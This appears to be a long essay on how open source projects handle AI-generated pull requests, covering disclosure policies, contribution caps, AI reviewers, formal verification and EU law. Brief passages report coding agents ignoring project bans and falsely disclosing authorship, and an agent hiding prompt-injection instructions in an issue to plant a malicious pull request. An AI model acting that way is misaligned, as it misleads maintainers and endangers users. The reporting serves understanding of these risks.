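Hashimoto calls this an "anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one, and many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI every day. A maintainer and a stranger could therefore submit identical code from the same model and be treated differently. The maintainers of mypy, a tool that checks Python code, make this distinction explicit. They close pull requests that are mostly AI-generated only when they come from new contributors.

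About a third of the 281 policies warn that maintainers may close poor AI work with little or no review, and 14% mention blocking people. Only 26 policies, or 9%, explicitly ban autonomous agents, but many others do so indirectly, since an agent working unattended can't satisfy a rule that a person must understand the code. Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden".

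Someone who contributes to several projects can easily break one project's rules by following another's. The maintainers of Kafka, a data-streaming system, accept a "Co-Authored-By:" line as disclosure. RustPython's maintainers ban that line and want an "Assisted-by:" line naming the tool and model, while those of Requests, another Python project, tell people to remove AI co-author tags. The makers of the database ClickHouse don't require contributors to disclose AI use. Several policies require disclosure only when AI's part was "significant" or "substantial". The maintainers of the Godot game engine are more specific and presume that changes under 15 lines are trivial.

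### Why disclosure is hard to enforce

Contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it invites a closer look and hiding it has no consequences unless somebody notices. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, try to counter this by promising no penalty for AI use and rejecting pull requests if they suspect that someone has hidden it. But they may wrongly suspect a beginner whose stiff, wordy descriptions read like a language model's.

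Programmers argued about whether AI rules can be enforced when GCC, a widely used compiler, adopted an AI policy. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* quotes one who wrote, "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another replied that liars have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write, and eventually slip up. A maintainer of Linux's manual pages said it was easy to tell when an occasional contributor had used AI for anything non-trivial, because the code mixed perfect lines with basic mistakes. But he knows only about the people he caught, and that mixture should become rarer as models improve.

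The reply about liars works best for contributors who stay with a project. Someone who sends one patch and disappears doesn't have to keep a lie consistent, and most of the senders in Vanderose and colleagues' slop sample had only one flagged pull request.

Disclosure is more likely to work when contributors don't expect it to hurt them. The maintainers of Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, encourage people to mention AI because it helps reviewers, and promise not to use the information to police which tools people use. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes attribution as strategic communication that developers adapt to the reaction they expect. They have some reason to be cautious, since the study of infrastructure code found a lower merge rate for disclosed agent work, whatever the cause.

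A further difficulty with agents is that a contributor may never have seen the rule their agent is breaking. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real issues from 49 projects with AI rules. Each agent had to fix the issue and prepare a pull request in an isolated sandbox, so nothing reached the project. The researchers then checked whether the agent had followed one particular rule.

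The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Left alone, they disclosed their AI authorship in 17% to 40% of the runs where the project required it, depending on the agent. In the 118 usable runs on projects that banned AI contributions, no agent declined the work because of the ban.

Some disclosures were false. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and on a DeepSeek model sometimes signed their work as Claude, Anthropic's model. Other agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A maintainer who tallied disclosures to see which tools caused trouble could blame the wrong company.

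Yang and colleagues then tested ways to improve compliance. When a message named the missing disclosure and asked the agent to fix it, agents corrected between 55% and 97% of the failures. A similar message about missing tests worked at least 90% of the time. Reminders rarely made agents obey bans. Agents refused in 3 of 116 runs when the ban was quoted in a file they loaded automatically. They withdrew in 13 of 117 runs when told afterwards that they had broken the ban and should withdraw. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, never withdrew.

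This is bad news for projects that rely on messages to agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell autonomous agents to stop and take the project off their list of targets. Yang and colleagues tested a similar approach, quoted bans, and found that it almost never worked. The four models they tested are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. The test was also a little unfair, since somebody had asked the agents to fix the issue. A careful operator would have checked the policy first, but maintainers write these rules for operators who are less careful.

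RedMonk calls the enforcement of bans largely symbolic, though bans can still deter people who would have sent something careless. There is some evidence that policies change behaviour. Hora and colleagues summarize a study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found more disclosure, more engagement by maintainers and richer discussion during review after projects adopted a policy. These results don't show that maintainers had less work, and richer discussion probably took more of their time. Projects that write a policy may also be starting to take review more seriously in general, which would produce some of the same changes.

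### Closing the door, or leaving it to members

Maintainers can limit who opens pull requests without having to work out who wrote the code. In 2026 GitHub let them accept pull requests only from collaborators, people the project has already given access, or turn pull requests off entirely. They can also temporarily restrict some users' activity. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors, so it has kept the restrictions optional.

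GitHub has also considered letting projects require a linked issue before anyone can open a pull request. This would help with unsolicited features, but most of the pull requests in the slop sample already linked to an issue.

GitHub has mixed motives, as it sells AI coding tools and benefits from activity on its site. heise online complains in the headline of *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* that GitHub doesn't clearly name the problem. RedMonk, whose clients include GitHub, reports that maintainers asked for a way to block issues written by GitHub's Copilot and GitHub refused. Maintainers couldn't filter these issues out either, because they appeared under the human user's name.

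Steve Ruiz, the founder of tldraw, which makes software for building digital whiteboards, decided in January 2026 to close all outside pull requests automatically. Part of the trouble came from Ruiz's own use of AI commands to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which described problems that didn't exist. Contributors fed these issues to their own AI tools, which produced pull requests to fix the imaginary problems.

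Ruiz also asked why he would want someone else to write code when writing it had become the easy part. De Icaza's experience with SwiftTerm suggests that a patch from a real user can still help, because it shows where the software fails. A project can keep that benefit without accepting pull requests. The maintainers of PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators and asked everyone else to open an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code. The maintainers can then look at the fix when they want it, or write their own.

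Ruiz said tldraw's closure would last only until GitHub provided better tools. GitHub's option to shut out everyone except collaborators mostly makes such a closure easier. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) mentions a few projects that went further and moved their main place of collaboration elsewhere.

Hashimoto's Vouch system lets newcomers take part, but only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. GitHub describes the system as experimental and compares it with older arrangements such as the Linux kernel's chain of sign-offs, in which each person who passes on a patch adds their name.

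Vouching would probably have stopped Kai Gritun's agent, which would have had to find somebody to vouch for it at nearly a hundred projects. It would have done little against Jia Tan, because Lasse Collin would gladly have vouched for him. People usually become known in a project through their work, but vouching requires newcomers to be known before they can do that work. They can still become known by joining discussions or reporting bugs, but this favours people who are confident or already have friends in the project.

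If several projects rely on Ghostty's public list of bad contributors, one maintainer's mistaken judgment could shut a person out of all of them. The projects' other maintainers might never see the code that led to that judgment.

### Apache DataFusion's autumn

The data-processing project DataFusion shows what more moderate limits can do. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

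Lamb used to believe that anyone who had taken the trouble to learn DataFusion deserved a proper review. He could no longer keep up with those reviews, which he found so demotivating that he questioned the future of open source. After a community discussion, the maintainers limited contributors without write access (the right to change the project's code directly) to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts. They declined pull requests from unsupervised agents. They also used a script to find unusually prolific accounts, and became much quicker to close pull requests when the sender ignored questions or replied with clearly unedited AI output.

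DataFusion also had to change where it ran its automated tests, which shared computing capacity with the rest of the Apache Software Foundation. Test jobs used to start within a minute or two, but on some days that autumn they waited more than seven hours. The maintainers moved outside contributors' tests to the contributors' own copies of the project, where the tests count against their owners' GitHub allowances. Waits in the main project fell back to minutes.

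This is the clearest improvement in Lamb's account, and it came from shifting a burden from the project to contributors. The cap also made contributors choose which changes mattered most to them and explain why, which helped the maintainers decide what to review.

By 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing. A cap on each account can't control the total when the number of accounts is growing. With a cap of three, 67 new accounts can add another 200 pull requests. A project could cap the total instead, but then the fastest senders, who are likely to be the ones with agents, would take the places.

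Some of the code DataFusion merged got better after Lamb began asking for changes far more often. One submission shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 that were easy to understand. The maintainers also stopped accepting a series of quick patches to one part of the program, each of which had caused new bugs, and started on a proper design. These gains came from stricter review, which takes up time the limits were supposed to save. The evidence is also one maintainer's account, without a comparison to a similar project that kept its rules unchanged.

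### What maintainers say they would adopt

DataFusion's mix of measures is fairly typical of what maintainers say they want. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and listed 11 strategies, then asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers rated the effort each strategy requires based on the interviews.

| Strategy | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
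|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Close pull requests with obvious warning signs unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
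| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before, or instead of, the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Average support falls from 69% for low-effort strategies to 41% for high-effort ones, as expected from people who already have too much to do. The least popular strategy is spreading the work among more volunteers, because someone has to find and train them.

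The survey measured what people would adopt, not what works, and disclosure got 63% support despite the enforcement problems. The researchers recruited mostly insiders, through their own networks and from among maintainers and contributors of the 294 projects in their other analysis. Someone who gave up after a project closed their first pull request probably didn't receive the questionnaire, and might have ranked closing pull requests without review lower.

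Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which easy defences protect reviewers now but leave the project without new maintainers later. New contributors take a long time to become regulars, so a project that shuts them out can look healthy for years. The argument is plausible, and earlier research on how people become maintainers supports parts of it. But most of these rules are less than a year old, so nobody could have measured any long-term loss yet.

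The researchers suggest instead asking contributors to show that they have engaged with the project, for example by explaining why a change is needed and what else they tried. A real user can answer in a few minutes, whereas somebody sending changes to fifty projects would need fifty sets of answers. An agent could write those too, and the researchers leave open how soon agents will learn to pass such checks. Faking a good answer still takes a little effort, and a maintainer can read a three-sentence explanation faster than a thousand lines of code.

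### Who loses their way in

A project that turns away strangers loses very little code in the short run. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and others, from before coding agents, in which casual contributors were nearly half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits (recorded changes). But the project also loses the chance that one of them would have stayed, and most projects need only a few people who stay.

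Newcomers were already having a harder time getting their work merged before most of the AI rules existed. Many projects label easy tasks as "good first issues" for newcomers. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. The share of issues with the label began to decline in January 2024. Newcomers took up the labelled issues about as often as before, but the share of their pull requests that projects merged fell from 61.9% to 42.2%. AI policies can't explain much of this, since projects wrote nearly all of their dedicated policy files after June 2025. AI-written submissions may explain some of the fall in merges, but the study doesn't separate them from other work.

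Maintainers have since found the "good first issue" label hard to use. Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that these issues used to attract ambitious young engineers, some of whom became regular contributors, but now attract a flood of AI-generated attempts in under 24 hours. Afroz and colleagues studied a mailing list for open source mentors, where one project reported blocking contributors for the first time in its ten years and another said it had stopped assigning issues. At least one project has banned AI on its easiest tasks, and matplotlib similarly reserves some of its easy tasks for people to learn on.

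Small fields have fewer maintainers to share the work. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a survey in which 81.7% of public quantum-computing projects depended on a single contributor. Organizers of a quantum hackathon where newcomers work on real projects report that unverified AI contributions have moved maintainers from mentoring to reviewing. A project with one maintainer and no newcomers has no one to take over when that maintainer stops.

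Generated submissions also hurt newcomers, whose careful fixes can end up waiting behind forty generated ones. CNCF's *sustaining open source in the age of generative ai* (2026) describes low-effort submissions as a hidden burden on every thoughtful contributor in the queue. Lamb was taking weeks to reply even to longstanding members of his own projects. Limits like DataFusion's cap of three hardly affect a newcomer with one good patch, and may get it read sooner. Closing to all outsiders, as tldraw did, helps the maintainers but leaves that newcomer no way to submit the patch.

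The newcomer's bigger problem may be how maintainers decide what to read first. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, and pull requests that other contributors have approved. He also favours GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Checking an account takes seconds, so this is a sensible way to ration attention, but it means judging the sender before the code. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which acceptance of pull requests varied with the contributor's status and with whether others could identify their gender, so maintainers have reason to be careful about which facts about a contributor they consider.

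A minimum account age is also weak protection against anyone as patient as Jia Tan, since an operator can register accounts today and leave them unused for a year. A beginner who has just found a bug is much less likely to wait.

Strangers sometimes help a project by reading what others submit. If myNetwork had accepted pull requests only from collaborators, the agent in the British government's test couldn't have opened its malicious one. Restricting comments to people the project already knew would still have let the agent's pull request reach the maintainer, and might have prevented Sinan Can Demir from posting his warning. A project under pressure therefore has a good reason to restrict pull requests before comments.

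Lamb thinks contributing to open source has become a less valuable way to learn programming, because AI tools teach well and answer faster than overworked maintainers. That may be true of programming, but it's less true of learning what a particular project needs and why it turned down an idea three years ago, which a future maintainer has to know. He admits that his priorities create a chicken-and-egg problem for people without a track record, but is confident that motivated contributors will find a way around it. Some certainly will, but in another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

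## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

DataFusion's limits reduce how much people have to review. A project can also let AI do some of the reviewing. In a survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they would probably adopt AI reviewers as a first filter. Current models can find real bugs, reproduce reported faults and prove that a program won't crash, but there is much less evidence for letting them decide what to merge.

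### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most changes. The paper lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of what is changing. It claims that agents can now meet each goal at lower cost than people. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and all the tests, whereas a person mostly reads the changed lines. It can also write and test a fix instead of leaving a comment. Research at Microsoft also found that human reviewers rarely catch deep bugs and mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change.

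Monperrus is most critical of the arrangement many projects have now, in which agents write code and people check it. Mistakes in long, plausible changes are hard to see, so reviewers approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster than people can read, and the growing queue turns review into a formality. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent was unsure or the change was risky. People would still approve new designs, high-risk changes and regulated code that someone must be legally accountable for.

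This describes the maintainers' problem well. If a project has 500 open pull requests and nobody has time to read them all, a rule that people must do so helps little. But the paper presents no new data, and much of what it cites is older than the agents it describes. For the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code, it cites a 2015 paper, which was written long before agents produced any. The main studies it cites on AI reviewers date from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do, but they can't show that these models match people. The paper also points out that agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real GitHub issues, to more than 80%. That test measures how well agents write fixes, which isn't the same as reviewing somebody else's.

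One company's records offer a rough test of the rubber-stamp claim. If reviewers there were approving defective AI-written code, the developers who submitted it should have had more bugs to fix afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers opened a bug-fix pull request within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled work than after other work. But they also opened a new-feature pull request 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. Either the reviews still worked or the code needed little reviewing, and the second explanation would fit Monperrus's view. The study calls the result suggestive because it couldn't determine whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

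### When only AI commented

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) tests vendors' optimism about AI review using 3,109 reviewed, agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset. AI reviewers working alone had only left comments, without formally approving a change or requesting another version, so the main comparison covers the 2,456 pull requests where people had also only left comments.

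| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without a merge | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| AI and people | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

These figures don't show that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people, which is what Chowdhury and colleagues conclude, though the conclusion may be true. People choose which pull requests to comment on, and probably choose ones that have some chance of being useful. An AI reviewer often comments automatically, including on experiments that nobody meant to merge and duplicates that a maintainer closes at a glance. The middle row fits this explanation, because when a person had commented too, the merge rate was only about five points below the rate for people alone. The low rate therefore seems to go with the absence of a person more than with the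 presence of an AI. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

A merge rate is also an odd way to score a reviewer, since one who correctly points out bad code should lower it.

The researchers blame noisy comments for the failures. In 60% of the 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, less than about a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem. But the researchers identified serious problems by keyword and didn't do the same count for merged pull requests, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. The most frequent "reviewer" in this group was GitHub's Advanced Security bot, which posts alerts from code scanners and isn't the kind of agent Monperrus has in mind. An earlier analysis they cite provides stronger evidence. It found that developers acted on 60% of people's comments, but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI reviewers'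 comments.

All of this evidence is old for this field, since the AIDev pull requests end in August 2025 and the AI reviewers used models from about that time or earlier.

### What newer evidence measures

Newer studies measure how common AI review is more than how good it is. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents in data up to April 2026, and at least 8.8% of them had an AI review. In the more popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI agents were the only commenters on 22.7% of such pull requests.

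The same product wrote and reviewed the code in about 84% of the cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found, as when Copilot reviews code written by Copilot. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the mistakes it tends to make and recommends several independent reviewers, but only 1.6% of the pull requests had a review from a different product. There is no obvious sign that products review their own code more leniently. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code left 58–65% more comments per pull request on their own work, though a small number of heavily commented pull requests account for most of the difference. Comment counts also can't show whether any comment identified the bug that mattered. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which reviews of agents' work concentrated on style, and in the controlled study of expert developers, AI reviews didn't help them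 find more serious problems.

AI has a better record when its only job is to look for flaws. The programmer pancake maintains radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, alone and as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes requesting a scan from Anthropic's service for open source projects and receiving 372 vulnerability reports two weeks later. Each included steps to reproduce the problem, and pancake found no false positives. Before the scan, pancake had already fixed everything an OpenAI tool found in the code. The new flaws were also left for pancake to fix alone, and the project's policy is to fix and disclose known flaws within 24 hours.

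Many flaws that scanners report cause a crash or a memory error, which a computer can detect. Logic bugs are harder to detect because the program keeps running while breaking a rule about how it should behave, like a shop that accepts the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. That result is encouraging for small projects, which can't build anything elaborate.

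### Vercel's software factory

Vercel, which sells web hosting, also makes AI SDK, a popular open source toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the system of agents Vercel built in response. Each agent has a single job, because one agent with many skills would have been harder to test and repair.

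On 24 July, for example, a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from a web search. One agent classified the request as a feature. Another confirmed that the feature was missing by writing a small program that tried to use it, then drafted a specification. A third wrote the code, ran a live search with Wikipedia blocked, and opened a pull request with the result attached. A review agent rated the risks as low and approved the pull request. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, then read the evidence and the code and merged it. The system also adapted the change for two older versions of the toolkit, and Grammel merged those adaptations too.

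Strangers write many of the issues and pull requests that these agents read, so each agent works in an isolated environment with only the credentials it needs. A person on the team has to approve every merge.

After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests that the project merged each week. They accounted for over 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell about 17%, from 1,022 to 844, and open bugs fell by about a quarter. These are good results for a month, but Vercel sells the services that the system runs on, and closing an issue doesn't always mean solving it. Grammel and Dodds give no figures for the time reviewers spent, bugs in the merged code, or what happened to the 800 pull requests.

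In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) reports that Grammel argues for using his own agents because a team comes to trust a particular agent by writing its instructions and seeing the results. That seems right, since a maintainer can't see the instructions behind an outside contributor's agent. The makers of Astro, a web framework, have a similar system that asks the user who reported a bug to confirm the proposed fix before any maintainer looks at it. This is sensible, because that user knows best whether the problem is gone. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, has gone further with a newer project, Flue, which automatically closes outside pull requests and turns them into issues or discussions.

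Projects that can build such systems often have paid staff. Vercel employs Grammel, and *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) describes another of the company's free projects, Next.js, as a lead-in to its paid hosting. Grammel and Dodds expect improving the factory to become a standard part of an engineer's job. For somebody like pancake, it would add to the work he already does unpaid. Vercel gives away a version with four agents, but the owner of a small library would still have to run it, pay for the models and read the output.

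### Approval on an agent's word

The person at the end of Vercel's process adds little protection if they merge whatever the review agent approves. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests, seemingly just because a coding agent has done so, and that this is making the code worse. He can't know what they read before approving, and he doesn't try to measure how often this happens. But he deals with these approvals as a maintainer, and has started reviewing approved pull requests before they are merged. On one, he asked the author to read the long generated comments and rewrite them in their own words. After a few rounds, the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

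Monperrus could take Lamb's report as confirmation that human approval has become a ritual and should be dropped. Lamb wants maintainers to go back to reading the code. He still gets plenty of AI-written code that is technically correct but fixes the wrong thing, meets a need that no user has, or treats a symptom instead of the cause. He admits that people write such code too. An AI reviewer that only checks whether the code matches its description would approve all of it.

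### Which checks can a maintainer hand over?

Agents are well suited to spotting duplicates, investigating failed tests and searching for known kinds of flaws, because a maintainer can check their answers quickly. For example, the maintainer can compare two pull requests that an agent reports as duplicates, or run the steps that trigger a bug it reports. A report that the code has no flaws is harder to check, so it deserves less weight.

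There is more dispute about whether an agent can decide if a project should accept a change. The decision depends on who will maintain the new code and what the maintainers want the software to become. An agent can help by finding an old discussion in which they rejected the same idea, and Vercel's analysis agent already assesses whether a request fits the toolkit's design. Monperrus argues that such questions belong in design documents, not in the review of each change. This may work for a company that plans its features, but open source maintainers often first learn of an idea from a stranger's pull request.

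An author's honesty is even harder to judge. AI can help when the code itself is malicious, and Sinan Can Demir used Claude to check the myNetwork pull request. But no reviewer, human or AI, could have found anything wrong with Jia Tan's early patches. A contributor can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, much as the agent in the British government's test hid some in an issue, and Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this. People can be manipulated too, as Lasse Collin was, but thousands of projects may rely on the same AI reviewer and share its weaknesses.

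### Proofs instead of opinions

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written so that a small program, the proof checker, can verify every step. An AI reviewer can approve faulty code, but the checker will reject an invalid proof even if the AI that wrote it was careless or dishonest.

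In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, showed that this can work on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements that, for every input under 64 MB, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof covers all of these inputs, of which fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction.

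The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), while Keles puts them at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Maintainers couldn't read either amount, but they don't have to. OpenNET adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to change a library's code to complete a proof, the proof applies to the changed version, so users benefit only if the maintainers accept the change.

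The proofs assume a program that runs on a RISC-V processor and does one thing at a time. Most servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the whole run of an ordinary Linux program on x86. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore not last long.

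A more lasting limit is that a program can be wrong, or malicious, without crashing. A date library that returned "1 January" for every input could still be proved never to crash, and so could a library with a backdoor. To rule these out, somebody has to write down exactly what the program should do. Sometimes a published standard already does this. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows its standard. Most libraries have nothing so precise. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications.

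GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, is built around that shift. A team agrees on what the software should do, an agent writes the code along with a proof, and people read a short record of the result before merging. GitHub Next hasn't measured how much time this saves. A maintainer who received such a proof from a stranger wouldn't have that prior agreement, so they would have to check the specification for omissions and would still have to decide whether the project needed the change.

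## Who is responsible in law for the checking, and who pays for it?

An unpaid maintainer who gives software away has no general legal duty to read or check an agent's pull request. Starting in December 2027, a European law will require companies to check the open source components in the products they sell, but a company may be able to comply without anyone reading the pull requests. AI companies have begun to fund open source security, but most of the money is for dealing with vulnerabilities rather than ordinary review.

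### What maintainers have agreed to

The licence is usually the only agreement between a maintainer and the people who use the code. The popular MIT licence supplies software "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", and adds that "in no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable" for damage. If a free library corrupts a company's records, the company bears the loss.

*I am not a supplier* (Depierre, 2022) uses this clause to argue against the idea of a software supply chain. A car maker has contracts with the firms that make its seats and cables, so it can make demands of them. A company that downloads a free library has no such contract with the volunteer who wrote it, so it can't impose rules about testing, releases or account security. Depierre sums up the licence as "If you use this, I owe you nothing." He would happily follow a company's rules as a supplier, at a negotiated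 price and under a different licence.

This is largely right as an account of what the parties have agreed. Depierre overstates it a little by claiming that every open source licence contains the same paragraph, since some disclaim liability only as far as the law allows. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce disclaimers for deliberate harm, so xz's licence probably wouldn't have protected Jia Tan.

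The disclaimer also protects people who contribute code. Under GitHub's long-standing terms of service, anyone who adds code to a licensed project normally provides it under the project's licence. Someone whose agent sends a faulty fix to an MIT-licensed library therefore offers it "as is" too, without promising the maintainer that it works. The maintainer hasn't promised users to check it either.

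### Who has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers. The Act covers only products supplied as part of a commercial activity, and its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude open source software that its maker doesn't monetise. These limits matter to volunteers because the definition of a manufacturer includes a person who develops software and markets it under their own name "free of charge".

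The Act is less clear about donations. One recital lists donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but adds that donations accepted without a profit motive don't count. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 mostly resolves this in maintainers' favour. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless the donation is in effect payment for access. Offering separate paid support doesn't show such an intention either, so curl's support contracts probably don't make its free releases commercial. The guidance isn't binding, though, and a court could read the Act differently.

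The Act also creates a category with lighter duties, the open source software steward. A steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. An individual can't be a steward, but a company set up by a maintainer might be. According to Orrick, if a person sells a paid version of their software alongside a free one, the free version is outside the Act, but a company that does the same has a steward's duties for the free version.

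| Who | Duties in December 2026 | Duties from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling a product that contains a free library | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Also check components, fix flaws in them and tell their maintainers |
| Steward | None | Have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Unpaid maintainer of a free library | None | None |
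| Outside contributor, including an agent's operator | None | None |

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, confirms that stewards don't have to report until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms that the other main duties start then too. The EU also exempted stewards from all fines.

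It is still unclear who counts as a steward. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, points out that the English text bars any manufacturer from being a steward, while the equally valid French text bars only the manufacturer of the supported product. The Commission's guidance goes further than either by letting one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that organizations giving only incidental support still have no clear exemption. These questions matter a lot to software companies and foundations, but hardly affect someone who maintains a free library alone.

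*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from OpenSSF, an open source security foundation, that 66% of practitioners were unaware of the Act or unready for it. Some of this is harmless, because many of them have nothing to comply with. But a volunteer who doesn't know the law will find it harder to refuse a company that tries to hand over its own compliance work.

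### How a company could comply without reading the code

Suppose a hobbyist maintains a date-handling library, and a company builds it into thermostats that it sells in Europe. In May 2028 the hobbyist merges an agent's pull request that contains a flaw, and attackers exploit the flaw to break into the thermostats. The company has to report the attack, fix its product, tell the hobbyist about the flaw, and share any fix it has written for the library. The hobbyist and the agent's operator have no duties under the Act.

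The company should also have exercised "due diligence" before it used the library. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to check the agent's work. But the recitals suggest fairly light ways to do it, depending on the risk, such as checking that a component gets regular security updates and has no publicly listed vulnerabilities. They also mention extra security tests. The first backdoored version of xz would have passed the two simpler checks, since the project was active and nobody had listed the flaw. A company that relies on such checks still depends on the maintainer having read the code.

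The duty to tell maintainers about flaws could also add to their work. If forty manufacturers use the same library and run similar scanners, the maintainer might receive forty reports of one flaw. The Linux kernel's security list has had this problem on a smaller scale. But some of these reports should come with a fix, and the Act doesn't require an unpaid maintainer to answer any of them.

### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

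The EU's 2024 AI Act is more explicit about the people who check AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying too much on its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

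A maintainer usually has the competence, and certainly has the authority to refuse a pull request, but the law doesn't require anyone to provide the training or support. One reason is that the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, along with safety components in regulated products, and writing code for a library doesn't normally fall into it.

Even if it were, the duty to assign an overseer would fall on the deployer, the person or organization using the system under its own authority. For an outside pull request, that is the agent's operator, since the maintainer isn't using the agent. The operator also couldn't meet the duty by counting the maintainer as its overseer, because it has neither assigned nor trained the maintainer.

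Maintainers don't take on the duty when their code is used in a finished product either. If software for ranking job applicants contains a free library, Article 26 requires somebody to oversee the rankings, not the library's pull requests. Article 25 also exempts suppliers of open source components from having to agree in writing to help the product's developer comply.

According to OSI's *EU AI Act and CRA*, most of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028, but the delay matters little here because these rules don't normally cover a maintainer's work.

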